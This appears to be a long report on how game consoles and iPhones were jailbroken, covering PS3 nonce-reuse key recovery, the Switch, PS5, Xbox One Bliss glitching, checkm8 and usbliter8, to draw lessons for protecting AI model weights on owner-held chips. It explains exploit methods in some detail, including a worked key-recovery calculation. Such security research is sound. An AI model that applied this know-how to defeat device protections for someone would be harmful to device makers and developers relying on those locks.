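### How a repeated random number gives away the private key

Sony used a standard signature method called ECDSA. To sign a file, the signer takes the file's hash as a number *z*, picks a secret random number *k*, and computes a number *r* that depends only on *k*. Nobody can feasibly work back from *r* to *k*. The signer then combines these with the private key *d*:

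*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) / *k* mod *n*

Here *n* is a fixed public number, and "mod *n*" means taking the remainder after division by *n*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Everyone can see *z*, *r*, *s* and *n*, but only the signer knows *k* and *d*.

Take numbers small enough to do by hand: *n* = 23, *d* = 7 and *k* = 3, with *r* = 5. For a file whose hash is 4, the signer gets

*s* = (4 + 5·7) / 3 = 39 / 3 = 13

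An outsider who sees this signature knows that 13*k* = 4 + 5*d* (mod 23). That is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs fit it, such as *k* = 1 with *d* = 11, *k* = 2 with *d* = 9, and *k* = 3 with *d* = 7. With *n* = 23 the outsider could try them all, but real values of *n* have dozens of digits. More signatures do not help if the signer picks a new *k* each time, because every new equation adds a new unknown.

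Now the signer signs a second file, whose hash is 10, and uses *k* = 3 again:

*s* = (10 + 5·7) / 3 = 45 / 3 = 15

The two signatures are (5, 13) and (5, 15). The outsider notices at once that *r* is the same in both, which gives away that *k* is too. There are now two equations for two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes *d*:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *k* mod *n*

and so

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *n*

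*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁) / *r* mod *n*

In the example, *k* = (4 − 10) / (13 − 15) = (−6) / (−2) = 3, and *d* = (13·3 − 4) / 5 = 35 / 5 = 7.

The outsider can now sign anything. For a homemade program whose hash is 20, *s* = (20 + 35) / 3 mod 23. Dividing 55 by 23 leaves a remainder of 9, and 9 / 3 = 3, so the signature is (5, 3). The real signer would have made the same signature with the same *k*, so no check can distinguish the two.

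According to Prado, Sony used the same constant *k* in every signature, so any two signatures were enough to recover the private key. Bushing and colleagues showed the code they had written to sign updates for their own Wii software. That code reads 30 fresh random bytes for each signature.

Hotz soon published one of Sony's private keys. Sony could sign later software with new keys and better random numbers, but the PlayStation 3 already contained loaders that accepted software signed with the old keys. Bushing and colleagues list two of those loaders, including the first to run, as parts that Sony could not update or revoke.

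### The Switch: a flaw in somebody else's boot ROM

Nintendo built the Switch, released in 2017, around Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. The chip's boot ROM includes a recovery mode that accepts software over USB when the console cannot start normally. In 2018 Kate Temkin and a group called ReSwitched disclosed that the recovery code did not properly limit how much data it copied into memory. An oversized transfer overwrote the address the processor would return to after copying, so the processor ran the sender's code instead.

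All of this happened before the boot ROM checked any signature, so the security Nintendo had built on top of it made no difference. The flaw resembles the one behind the checkra1n iPhone jailbreak, which was also in a boot ROM's USB code. USB is one of the few sources of outside input a boot ROM has to handle, and its code is complicated.

Nintendo could not repair the millions of Switches it had already sold. Later units with a revised chip, the Tegra X1+, do not have the flaw.

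### The PlayStation 5: reading a bootloader is not signing one

Late on 31 December 2025, someone published what they presented as the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. The supposed keys spread quickly across forums and wikis, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* (2026). Sony had made no statement when Tom's Hardware published *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, which treated the keys as alleged.

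Several accounts greatly overstated what the leaked keys could do. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which much of the press relied on, claimed that an attacker with the keys "can sign a custom Bootloader". Wccftech described more than 60 million consoles as "effectively 'unlocked' for life", though the same article said that the keys decrypt the bootloader. Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, assumed that decrypting the bootloader gives control over what the console runs. TechSpot said the keys verify the bootloader's signature.

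These accounts mix up keys that do different jobs:

| Key | Where the maker keeps it | What somebody who obtains it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | In every console | Read the bootloader, and encrypt other files the same way |
| Public key | In every console | Check signatures, which does no harm |
| Private key | With the maker only | Sign a new bootloader that consoles accept |

A console that receives an encrypted bootloader must contain the key to decrypt it. Anyone who extracts that key can read the bootloader, and can also change it and encrypt it again so that the console will decrypt the changed version. But the change alters the hash, so the signature no longer matches. Making a new valid signature requires the private key, which Sony has no reason to put in a console. If the leaked strings were the keys that check signatures, as TechSpot reported, the leak would matter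 even less, because a public key is safe to publish.

The first Xbox's boot block also relied on a secret key for its check, so anyone who read the key could forge a bootloader. Sony has not published how the PlayStation 5's boot ROM makes its check, so the leaked keys could in principle allow the same forgery. Later events are strong evidence that they don't. If the keys could sign, owners could start their own bootloader on any existing console, whatever its firmware, but eleven months after the leak, hackers were still looking for separate flaws in each new version of Sony's software.

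The leak still does lasting damage. Hackers can study the bootloader for mistakes, as they did with decrypted code on the PlayStation 3. Sony cannot change keys put in the chip at the factory, so the leaked keys can decrypt any new bootloader for existing consoles.

Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, recalled that he and Adam Shostack had written in 1999 about the same problem with smart cards, which is how to give people devices containing secrets they must not learn. Losing a decryption key does Sony limited damage, because a separate signature still protects what the console runs. An AI developer has no similar second protection once somebody has decrypted the weights.

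### How far hackers had got by December 2026

To break a PlayStation 5 completely, an attacker usually gets code running inside an ordinary program, such as a game or the Blu-ray player, then exploits a flaw in the kernel, and then another in the hypervisor.

The first step of a jailbreak achieves little on its own. At the end of 2025, hackers showed a way into the PlayStation 5 through the PlayStation 4 edition of *Star Wars: Racer Revenge*, and second-hand copies rose sharply in price. But GamesRadar+'s *Breakthrough PS5 jailbreak that sent Star Wars: Racer Revenge prices skyrocketing* explains that Sony had blocked the next step years earlier, around firmware version 8. Buyers with recent firmware therefore could not use the game to complete a jailbreak.

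Public exploits for the PS5's hypervisor long covered only early firmware. Byepervisor, for example, works on versions 1 and 2. In spring 2026, Andy Nguyen released software that starts Linux on versions 3 and 4. It uses a flaw that Sony had at least partly fixed in version 5, in 2022, according to Hackaday's *Running Linux On The PS5 With A Hypervisor Exploit* (2026). The software does not alter Sony's firmware, so its effect is not permanent. Slashdot's *Developer Abandons 'PS5 Linux' Project After Sony Patches AI-Discovered Exploit* (2026) reports that Nguyen gave up the project in September.

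Later that month hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak that worked on far more consoles. It covered firmware 7.00 to 13.60 on both the standard PS5 and the PS5 Pro. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) noted that this included most consoles then on sale, and that the jailbreak apparently ran *Marvel's Wolverine*, a game two weeks old. It did not cover the newest firmware, 14.00, which Sony had released a couple of weeks before.

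Sony responded on 1 October by releasing version 14.10 (Gameblog, *La PS5 s'offre déjà une nouvelle mise à jour d'urgence*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) described a hypervisor exploit for version 13.60. By 20 October, a video had appeared of an apparent kernel exploit on 14.10, but according to *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026), cracking games on that version would also require a new hypervisor exploit.

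Sony released version 14.20 the next day, 14.22 on 2 November, 14.23 on 18 November and 14.40 on 3 December. The notes for all four mention security fixes. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reported that the jailbreaks available in early December worked only on older firmware. A hacker known as Jordy, who had received $50,000 from Sony for reporting a flaw in September, had just warned owners who wanted a jailbreak not to update past 14.23. That may mean a flaw in 14.23 had yet to be made public, but Jordy did not explain the warning.

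The Switch 2, which Nintendo released in 2025, had held up better. On 18 October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid, known as pepsipu, published a partial jailbreak for the latest firmware, 23.0.1. It starts from a bug in SmileBASIC 4, a programming app for the original Switch that also runs on the new console. It lets owners run homemade software, modify games and copy saves. It does not reach the kernel and is gone after a restart, according to VICE's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Surfaces Online and Allows Mario Kart World Mods*. Hajhamid, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Researcher Claims To Have Successfully Jailbroken Nintendo Switch 2* (2026), called it the first such exploit for the console to his knowledge. The app has since disappeared from Nintendo's shop, according to mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2026).

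Hajhamid found the flaw with the help of Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool. He connected it to two consoles and a mechanical switch that restarted them, so that it could run tests on real hardware. The Geek's *SmileBasic 4 помогла частично взломать Nintendo Switch 2 без модчипа* reported that the search took him about two weeks. This is one person's account of one partial break, and he had the skill to build the test rig. Still, the locks described so far held partly because few people had the patience to look for flaws, and tools like Codex reduce the patience needed, though makers can use the same tools to find flaws first.

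### What a maker can repair

Whether a maker could undo a break depended mostly on where the flaw was, and much less on how clever the attack was.

| Where the flaw was | Cases | What the maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software that the maker can update | Xbox 360 hypervisor, the Wii's main signature check, PlayStation 3 USB code, PlayStation 5 kernel and hypervisor | Repair sold consoles, if their owners update |
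| Code fixed at the factory | Wii bootloader, Switch boot ROM | Correct new units only |
| Keys that sold consoles depend on | First Xbox, PlayStation 3, PlayStation 5 | Change the keys in new units only |
| The chip's physical behaviour | Xbox 360 reset glitch | Redesign the hardware of new units |

A repair in the first row lasts only if the console also blocks older versions of its software. Hackers undid one repair on the Xbox 360 and another on the PlayStation 3 by reinstalling the earlier software.

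Owners can also decline to update so that they can keep a jailbreak. Sony cannot force an update on a console that stays offline, but it can make new games require one. *Marvel's Wolverine* needs firmware 13.40 and the game's latest update needs 13.60, while Sony told players that *Grand Theft Auto 6* needed 14.23. An owner who stays on 13.60 to keep Relapse therefore cannot play *Grand Theft Auto 6* unless somebody finds a way round the requirement. Makers also block jailbroken consoles from online play, as Sony does on the PlayStation 4.

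This pressure works because a console is worth less without a supply of new games. A frozen AI model that runs offline is complete when delivered, so its developer has little to withhold from an owner who refuses an update. The developer could withhold later models, but the owner may be content with the current one.

A new hardware revision doesn't fix the consoles already sold. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* (2026) reports that early, unpatchable PlayStation 3 and Switch units became sought after on the second-hand market. People can therefore buy a console with a permanent flaw for years after production ends. The same would be true of an AI chip with a flaw in its boot ROM. A developer could stop releasing models to chips of that revision if remote attestation reliably identified them, but the models already on those chips would stay exposed.

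## Case report: the Xbox One, unbroken for twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly took full control of it until March 2026. Hackers had jailbroken its rival, the PlayStation 4, by 2016, according to Kotaku. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* quotes Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, calling the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". No other console is better evidence that a lock can hold against a device's owner.

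### A lock priced at ten games

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and helped design the console with Microsoft's hardware team and the chip maker AMD, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. He explained the design publicly at the 2019 Platform Security Summit. 3mdeb, a firmware company whose founder also spoke there, sets out his reasoning in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019).

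An engineer who secures a PC can assume its owner wants it secure. But console makers sell their machines for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games, so an owner who copies games threatens the business.

Chen's team assumed that the owner would open the case, attach equipment to any wire, and swap any part for an imitation. They trusted only the processor chip, because its 28-nanometre circuits are so small that altering them would cost an owner far too much. They treated everything the processor read from flash storage, the hard disk or the disc drive as a possible forgery. Chen (2019) says in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the team did not trust the working memory either.

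The team aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. Above that price, most owners would do better to buy the games. The team did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip makers use.

The price of ten games is a sensible target for the cost of an attack when each console owner has to pay for it separately. An AI model's weights need to be extracted only once, so an attack on them would have to cost more than they are worth to the richest person who wants them.

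### The boot ROM

A small security processor inside the Xbox One's main chip starts before anything else. It checks and decrypts the next stages of software, and only then lets the main processor run. It also uses fuses to block old versions.

The security processor's boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* reports that Chen considered a mistake there the only software error Microsoft could not recover from. Microsoft wrote the code itself instead of taking it from a supplier, as console makers normally would, and reviewed it heavily. In a Hacker News discussion, crtasm's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, Mike Hearn comments that the code has no bugs. That is hard to prove, but somebody read the code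 off the chip with an electron microscope, and the attack that eventually worked did not rely on a software mistake.

Hackers had beaten the Xbox 360 by disturbing its processor, so Microsoft expected them to try again and added several defences:

- The boot ROM pauses 37 times for random periods. The pauses account for about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it runs, so an attacker cannot tell from a clock which instruction is running.
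- Blown fuses switch off the diagnostic codes that would show how far the start-up has got.
- Thirteen checkpoints keep a running hash of the steps completed, and the console resets if a step is missing or out of order.
- A memory protection unit divides the work into compartments. Someone who hijacks the code that reads from storage can reach only the memory that this code needs.
- The next bootloader must pass two signature checks that use different mathematics.

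### Keys that change with the software

Microsoft designed the layers above the boot ROM expecting hackers to break some of them. A hypervisor runs several operating systems side by side, as Xbox One Research's *FAQ* explains. HostOS controls the hardware, SystemOS runs the menus and apps, and a third runs the games. A hacker who takes over SystemOS still doesn't control the other two.

The decryption keys limit the damage further. The security processor can use the console's global key only while the boot ROM is running, and each later key is available only at the stage that needs it. A simplified version shows the principle:

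next key = Hash(current key followed by the hash of the next stage)

The console erases the current key before the next stage starts. Suppose hackers take over the kernel in version 10 and read its key. Microsoft then releases version 11, which has a different hash and so a different key. To calculate the new key, the hackers would need the key from the stage before the kernel, which the console has already erased and which they cannot work out from the kernel's key.

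Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference abstract, calls this arrangement a "morphing key tree". Breaking one version did not let anyone decrypt or run later updates and games. The PlayStation 5's leaked keys, by contrast, remain useful against new bootloaders.

### Developer mode and the missing motive

Microsoft also gave hobbyists an official way to run their own software. An owner can register an ordinary Xbox One for developer mode, restart it, and install homemade programs and emulators of older consoles. Commenters on Hacker News recall that this used to cost about $20 and later became free.

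A console in developer mode loads different keys from one in retail mode, so the keys that decrypt commercial games are not there to steal. According to Xbox One Research, a signed certificate valid for only one console specifies which developer features the security processor allows.

Several of these commenters think developer mode helps to explain why the Xbox One went unbroken for twelve years. On most consoles, hobbyists who want to run homemade software look for flaws alongside people who want free games. On the Xbox One, developer mode already let hobbyists run their own software. Pirates also had less to gain, because most of the console's games were available on PC, often in better versions. The Xbox One was also less popular than the PlayStation 4, which outsold it two to one, according to Kotaku.

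Another commenter disagrees, saying that the people who broke the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and were "just outgunned". Official access can also help attackers, as it did when George Hotz attacked the PlayStation 3's hypervisor from Linux. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* lists at least three ways hackers got administrator rights in the Xbox One's developer mode, but none unlocked commercial games, because the console had not loaded the keys.

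The Xbox One had a strong lock, an official outlet for hobbyists and few exclusive games, so we cannot tell from its record how much each contributed to keeping it unbroken. Microsoft has since moved further towards hobbyists, announcing a division called Xbox Labs in October 2026. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod First Wins* (Barr, 2026) describes the division as an embrace of AI-assisted modding.

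### What hackers got before 2026

Hackers found flaws in the Xbox One during those twelve years, including one in its web browser. But the browser could reach the network only while the console was signed in to Xbox Live, and signing in required the latest update, so nobody could keep an old, vulnerable version and use the flaw online.

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the kernel of SystemOS. It worked on ordinary consoles, including the newer Xbox Series X and Series S. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records that Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app that the exploit started from. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, one of the developers said that it was not a jailbreak, because SystemOS is the part of the console that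 owners can already control in developer mode. Brandt later wrote that he would not call it a proper hack, since it never reached HostOS.

A second result from the same month matters more for AI. Xbox One Research had found that a malformed save for the game *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* could run code inside the game's own operating system. The code could then make the console open another game that the owner had a licence for, and copy out the decrypted files. When an update blocked the method, the group found a variation that worked on two later versions. Brandt wrote that he and Kirkpatrick had not expected to be able to reach decrypted games from inside the game's operating system. One Hacker News commenter describes friends using copied files to run the Xbox One edition of *Minecraft* on a PC.

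About ten years and eight months after the launch, hackers could read Xbox One games without breaking the boot ROM or the hypervisor. This did little to enable piracy on the console itself, because an ordinary Xbox One still would not run an altered copy. But a developer whose frozen AI model was copied the same way would lose control of it.

### Bliss

Markus Gaasedelen, also known as Doom, presented the attack he calls Bliss at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. He had started in early 2024, and had never glitched hardware before. ConsoleMods Wiki records that he ran code in the boot ROM one May before the talk, which must have been in 2024 or 2025. By that date, the boot ROM had survived for ten and a half or eleven and a half years.

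Bliss is a form of fault injection. For a fraction of a microsecond, Gaasedelen collapsed the voltage supplied to part of the chip.

At first he could not tell what the processor was doing. Its power consumption gave some clues, because different operations draw different amounts of current. He then disturbed the voltage very early in start-up to get past the fuse check that kept the diagnostic codes off, and the console began to output codes showing its progress.

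He then targeted the moment when the boot ROM copies the beginning of the next bootloader from the storage chip. During the copy, the processor's registers (its small internal stores) held data he had written to that chip. A disturbance as the copy finished stopped the processor from restoring the registers' earlier contents, so it used one of his values as the address of its next instruction. This happened before the boot ROM had checked the bootloader's signature.

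The memory protection unit still confined him to one compartment. He removed this limit by adding a disturbance earlier in the same start-up, which made the processor leave the loop that sets up the compartments without ever switching them on. The thirteen checkpoints evidently did not detect the skipped step. Code from the storage chip could then take over the whole security processor.

Semiconductor Engineering puts the chance of success at about 1% for each of the two disturbances, so the chance that both work in the same start-up is

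0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. Without the compartments, an attacker would have needed about a hundred tries instead. Each success took Gaasedelen between one and thirty minutes, according to The CyberSec Guru. Ten thousand restarts in thirty minutes is five or six a second. If Microsoft had added another independent defence that an attacker could also beat one time in a hundred, the average would rise to a million restarts, or about two days at that speed. Layers like these multiply the attacker's work, but a machine does the work, and a failed attempt costs almost nothing.

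Finding the right moments took far longer than using them. Gaasedelen searched for them with automated campaigns of roughly 100,000 to several million restarts, which wore out several storage chips.

Microsoft cannot update the boot ROM in consoles it has sold, and the attack takes effect before the console derives its later keys. The attacker can therefore decrypt every later stage, even though the keys change, and skip the signature checks.

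### Limits of the attack

Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss only on the original 2013 model. To use it, an owner has to open the console, remove some components and solder wires to the board. By the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, and later models divide start-up between two processors. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the detectors, but he has no plans to try.

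Repeating the attack is much easier than discovering it. The CyberSec Guru says it needs only a cheap microcontroller, a few wires and basic soldering, so the parts would cost well under Microsoft's $600 target. TechSpot mentions speculation that the attack might be built into a modchip, a small board that owners solder into a console. Modchips made the Xbox 360's reset glitch easier, and Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* (2026) describes a man who gave up on it in 2017 and succeeded in 2026.

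No Xbox One modchip or independent reproduction of Bliss seems to have appeared publicly since March. In the same Hacker News discussion, Hearn wrote that a modchip was unlikely because distributing one would be illegal under American copyright law and it would fit only the 2013 machines. He added that an altered console might still not be safe online, since Microsoft's servers can identify it as a 2013 model. Gaasedelen says he wants to help people repair old consoles and preserve games, and that he no longer plays games.

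There is no known break of the boot ROM in the Xbox Series X and Series S, but this is weaker evidence of security than the Xbox One's record. Hearn noted in March that nobody had investigated them. In 2024, the Collateral Damage exploit did reach the operating system that runs their apps.

### Two readings of twelve years

Some Hacker News commenters took Bliss as proof that a determined person who has the device in hand will eventually get in. The case for this is strong. Microsoft had reviewed its code until nobody found a bug, and had expected glitching and built defences against it, yet one researcher still broke the 2013 model after about two years of work. Gaasedelen also used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM, which let him simulate attacks without needing many consoles. That kind of work is likely to get easier.

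Others replied that the protection had worked. Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, more than five years before the talk, and one commenter called the effort a success if it held for a year and a triumph if it lasted the whole generation. Chen's $600 target supports this view, because his team was trying to make piracy not worth the money while Microsoft was selling games for the console. There is no sign that piracy ever became worthwhile.

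The second reading better describes what Microsoft wanted and achieved. It applies to AI only where the developer's aim is also commercial, such as keeping customers from copying a model until a better one replaces it. A developer that freezes a model because an altered version would be dangerous needs the lock to hold until the danger has passed, which may be long after it stops selling the model.

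## Case reports: iPhone jailbreaks from 2007 to 2026

The first iPhone's lock lasted days, compared with twelve years for the Xbox One's. Apple began selling the phone at the end of June 2007, and hackers released a jailbreak tool in July. Apple has strengthened the lock almost every year since, so hackers have had to move from one kind of flaw to another.

### From a web page to a chain of flaws

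In October 2007 owners could jailbreak an iPhone by opening a website called JailbreakMe. The site sent Safari, the phone's browser, a malformed picture that ran code when Safari opened it. Safari had full administrator rights on those phones, so one flaw was enough. A new version of the site in August 2010 needed two flaws, one in how the phone read fonts inside PDF files and one in the kernel. Apple repaired both within two weeks. The repair was urgent because any other website could have used the same flaws on visitors who had not asked for a jailbreak.

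Some early jailbreaks, which hackers call untethered, also survived a restart. iClarified's archive (2026) includes one for iOS 5.0.1 by the hacker pod2g. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that after iOS 9, released in 2015, nobody showed another untethered jailbreak on a current iPhone until October 2026.

A jailbreak that relies only on a kernel flaw does not survive a restart, because the chain of trust then loads clean software. To persist, it needs a second flaw, usually in how a signed program handles one of the owner's files. Most public jailbreaks of the past ten years did not use a second flaw, so after a restart the phone works normally but is no longer jailbroken. The owner then opens an app or connects a computer to repeat the jailbreak.

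Breaking the kernel also became less useful. Lars Fröder, who develops a jailbreak called Dopamine, explained the problem in a 2025 talk. According to iDownloadBlog's *Lars Fröder, developer of Dopamine jailbreak, shares full video presentation*, a hacker who controls the kernel still faces two protections:

- Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced with the A12 chip in 2018. A pointer is a number that holds a memory address, and hackers often take over a program by changing one. The chip attaches a short code, computed with a secret key, to certain pointers and rejects any pointer whose code is wrong.
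- The Page Protection Layer, which still lets only signed code run.

An app also starts inside a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' files and most of the system, so a jailbreak may need another flaw to reach the kernel. Apple also guards against attacks through the phone's smaller processors. At start-up, iBoot loads their firmware into memory that the hardware then locks. The Xbox 360 did not check the firmware of its system management controller, and hackers used that gap to restore an old kernel.

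A jailbreak needs a flaw for every step, but Apple's mistakes still made jailbreaking easier in occasional years. In August 2019 a jailbreak for iOS 12.4 used a kernel flaw that Apple already knew about, and Apple closed it in about a week, according to Apfelpatient (2019). In May 2020 a jailbreak called unc0ver used a kernel flaw that Apple did not know about. Its developers told Vice that it worked on every iOS device on the day of release, which no jailbreak had done since iOS 10. One of them, known as Pwn20wnd, said that iPhones become more secure every year because Apple learns from public jailbreaks and from attacks it discovers. Hackers therefore usually lose the use of a flaw after they publish it.

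### checkm8

Apple can patch a kernel flaw in days, but not a flaw in the boot ROM. In September 2019 a hacker known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploits a mistake in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X (chips A5 to A11). It affected hundreds of millions of devices, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019). Checkm8 was the first public boot ROM exploit for the iPhone since 2010, when George Hotz released limera1n for the A4 and earlier chips.

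Jailbreakers said that checkm8 would also let owners install older versions of iOS without Apple's approval. With an A11 phone, Ana from the earlier example could have bypassed the server that rejected her request.

The checkra1n jailbreak, which uses checkm8, came out six weeks later. Seven years on, iPhones with these chips can still be jailbroken. iClarified (2026) recommends a similar tool, palera1n, for A8 to A11 devices on their latest firmware. As with checkra1n, the owner has to run it again after a restart.

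### usbliter8

On 18 June 2026 the same thing happened to the next two generations of chips, the A12 and A13 in the iPhone XS, XR and 11. The flaw also affects the S4 and S5 chips in some Apple Watches. According to Belic (2026, *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door*), its discoverers work for Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona company that sells hacking tools to government agencies. They reported it to Apple before publishing.

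Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the flaw to the USB controller, a circuit designed by Synopsys, a seller of ready-made chip components, rather than by Apple. Each request a computer sends over USB should be exactly eight bytes long. The controller writes it straight into memory and moves a pointer forward to where the next request will go. There is room for three requests, or 24 bytes. When a fourth arrives, the controller moves the pointer back by 24 bytes and writes over the first.

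The controller also accepts requests that are too short. It moves the pointer forward only by the amount it has written, but always back by 24, so after three short requests the pointer lands before the start of its own space. Each repetition moves it further back, into memory that the boot ROM is using for something else, and the controller writes the sender's data there.

Exploiting this fault also depends on a separate unit in Apple's chips that limits which parts of memory a component such as the USB controller can reach. The boot ROM of the A12 and A13 leaves that unit in a mode that allows all access. From the A14 onward, Apple appears to have set it correctly, so it blocks the controller's stray writes. The A11 is safe from usbliter8 for a different reason, which is that its USB software resets the pointer to the right place after every request, but it is still vulnerable to checkm8.

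The A14 fixed the flaw in 2020, almost six years before anyone published it. Apple had either noticed the flaw by then or fixed it by chance.

An attacker needs physical access to the phone. The boot ROM accepts data over USB only in a repair mode called DFU, which someone has to start by hand, and it finishes running long before the phone can open a web page or receive a message. The attacker also has to plug the phone into a special circuit board, after which the attack takes less than two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The attacker can then start an altered iBoot that Apple never signed. Pointer authentication made the attack considerably harder on the A13 but did not prevent it.

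The attack takes over the main processor, but the Secure Enclave starts from its own boot ROM and keeps running Apple's code. 9to5Mac explains that passcodes and encrypted files therefore stay protected. Paradigm Shift warns that controlling the main processor gives an attacker more ways to attack the Enclave, but has not demonstrated a successful attack on it.

Owners can do little except buy a newer phone, which Paradigm Shift advises. New versions of iOS do not remove the flaw. In August, Cyber Security News' *Researchers Successfully Booted Jailbroken Version of iOS 27* described researchers starting an altered test version of iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro, then almost seven years old.

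Like the Switch flaw and checkm8, usbliter8 involves USB, but it starts from a hardware fault in a component that Apple bought from another company. AI chips also contain components from outside suppliers, and a developer relying on the chips' boot ROMs would inherit those suppliers' mistakes.

### Memory tags on the iPhone 17

Most of the software flaws in this history are memory errors, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it was allocated or keeps using the block after releasing it. Hackers exploit these errors to take control of the program. In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17. MIE is designed to stop a program as soon as it makes such an error.

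The system gives each small block of memory a secret tag from 0 to 15. Suppose a program owns a block tagged 9, and the next block is tagged 5. The program's pointer also carries the tag 9. If the program writes past the end of its block into the next one, the chip compares 9 with 5 and refuses the write, and the system shuts the program down. If the program frees its block and the system reassigns it with a new tag, say 12, the old pointer no longer works either.

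An attacker who guesses a tag will be right about one time in 16 if all the values are equally likely, and an attack that needs two separate guesses will work about one time in 256. Each wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record. This is a serious obstacle for spyware on a stranger's phone, where repeated crashes may attract attention, but less of one for owners attacking their own phones, because they can restart and try again.

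Memory tags only help while they are secret. Processors run some instructions before they know whether they will need them, and the time this takes can reveal a tag. Researchers used this to bypass memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a chip in which tags cannot influence this early execution, and a system that often reseeds the random number generator that produces new tags.

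Apple's own attack team tried to break the design from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild spyware attacks that had worked on earlier iPhones so that they would work against the new protection, replacing blocked steps with newly discovered flaws, but could not rebuild any of them. Apple concedes that a mistake within a single block can still get through, because all the memory there has the same tag, but calls such cases extremely rare. It claims that the protection will make attacks far more expensive to develop and maintain.

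A company's test of its own product deserves some caution, but a firm with the opposite interest got a similar result. Elcomsoft sells police and other investigators a tool that copies data from iPhones by exploiting flaws in iOS. In April 2026 it extended the tool to iOS 26.0 and 26.0.1 on most iPhones and iPads that run those versions. *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* (Afonin, 2026) reports that on the iPhone 17, the same exploit against the same version of iOS makes the tool crash in its first step. Because only the chips differed, the comparison isolates the effect of the new hardware fairly well. However, it tests only one firm's exploits, which Elcomsoft had not designed to defeat MIE.

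### The first iOS 26 jailbreak

Apple released iOS 26 on 15 September 2025. The first public jailbreak for it, Fröder's Dopamine 3.0, arrived 326 days later, on 7 August 2026. It works on versions 26.0 and 26.0.1, on devices with an A12 or A13 chip, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). The 2018 iPhones with an A12 cannot run iOS 26, so on that chip the new support is useful only for iPads.

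Few people could use the jailbreak, because Apple had released version 26.4 by the end of April and owners who had kept up with updates could not normally return to an older version. It was for people who had deliberately not updated their devices for most of a year, like Ben with version 8. Dopamine 3.0 also added support for every device running iOS 16.5.1 to 17.3.1, which covered more kinds of phone but only on even older software.

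In his 2025 talk, Fröder saw little future for jailbreaking iOS 17 or newer on A12 or newer chips unless somebody published a series of new flaws and bypasses. He then published them himself, at least for two old iOS versions on two old chips.

### iOS 27 and the newest phones

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, and the first jailbreak came 32 days later. On 16 October a team from the security company Calif, including the German researcher Stefan Esser, demonstrated it at the Hexacon conference in Paris. The jailbreak ran on an iPhone 18 Pro with iOS 27.0.1, got past Apple's memory tags and survived a restart.

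Calif went further twice in the next three weeks. On 23 October it jailbroke the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, hours after the phone went on sale. Daily Pakistan's *iPhone Duo Hacked within Hours of Launch* notes that Calif did not clearly show that this jailbreak survives a restart. On 3 November Calif released a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode switched on. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people whom spyware makers may target, such as journalists. It blocks most message attachments and restricts web pages. The attack came in a PDF file sent by AirDrop, Apple's system for passing files between nearby devices, and the recipient had to accept the file.

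Apple had already released iOS 27.2 on 26 October. Esser said that this update fixed most of the flaws behind the earlier jailbreaks (iTnews, *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*, 2026). Yet *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the phone in the November video stays jailbroken after updating to 27.2. An update replaces the system's files and keeps the owner's, so whatever restarts the jailbreak may be among the owner's files. The jailbreak may also have interfered with the update. Calif has published no technical details, and it is unclear whether a phone already running 27.2 can be jailbroken (Appleosophy, *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?*, 2026).

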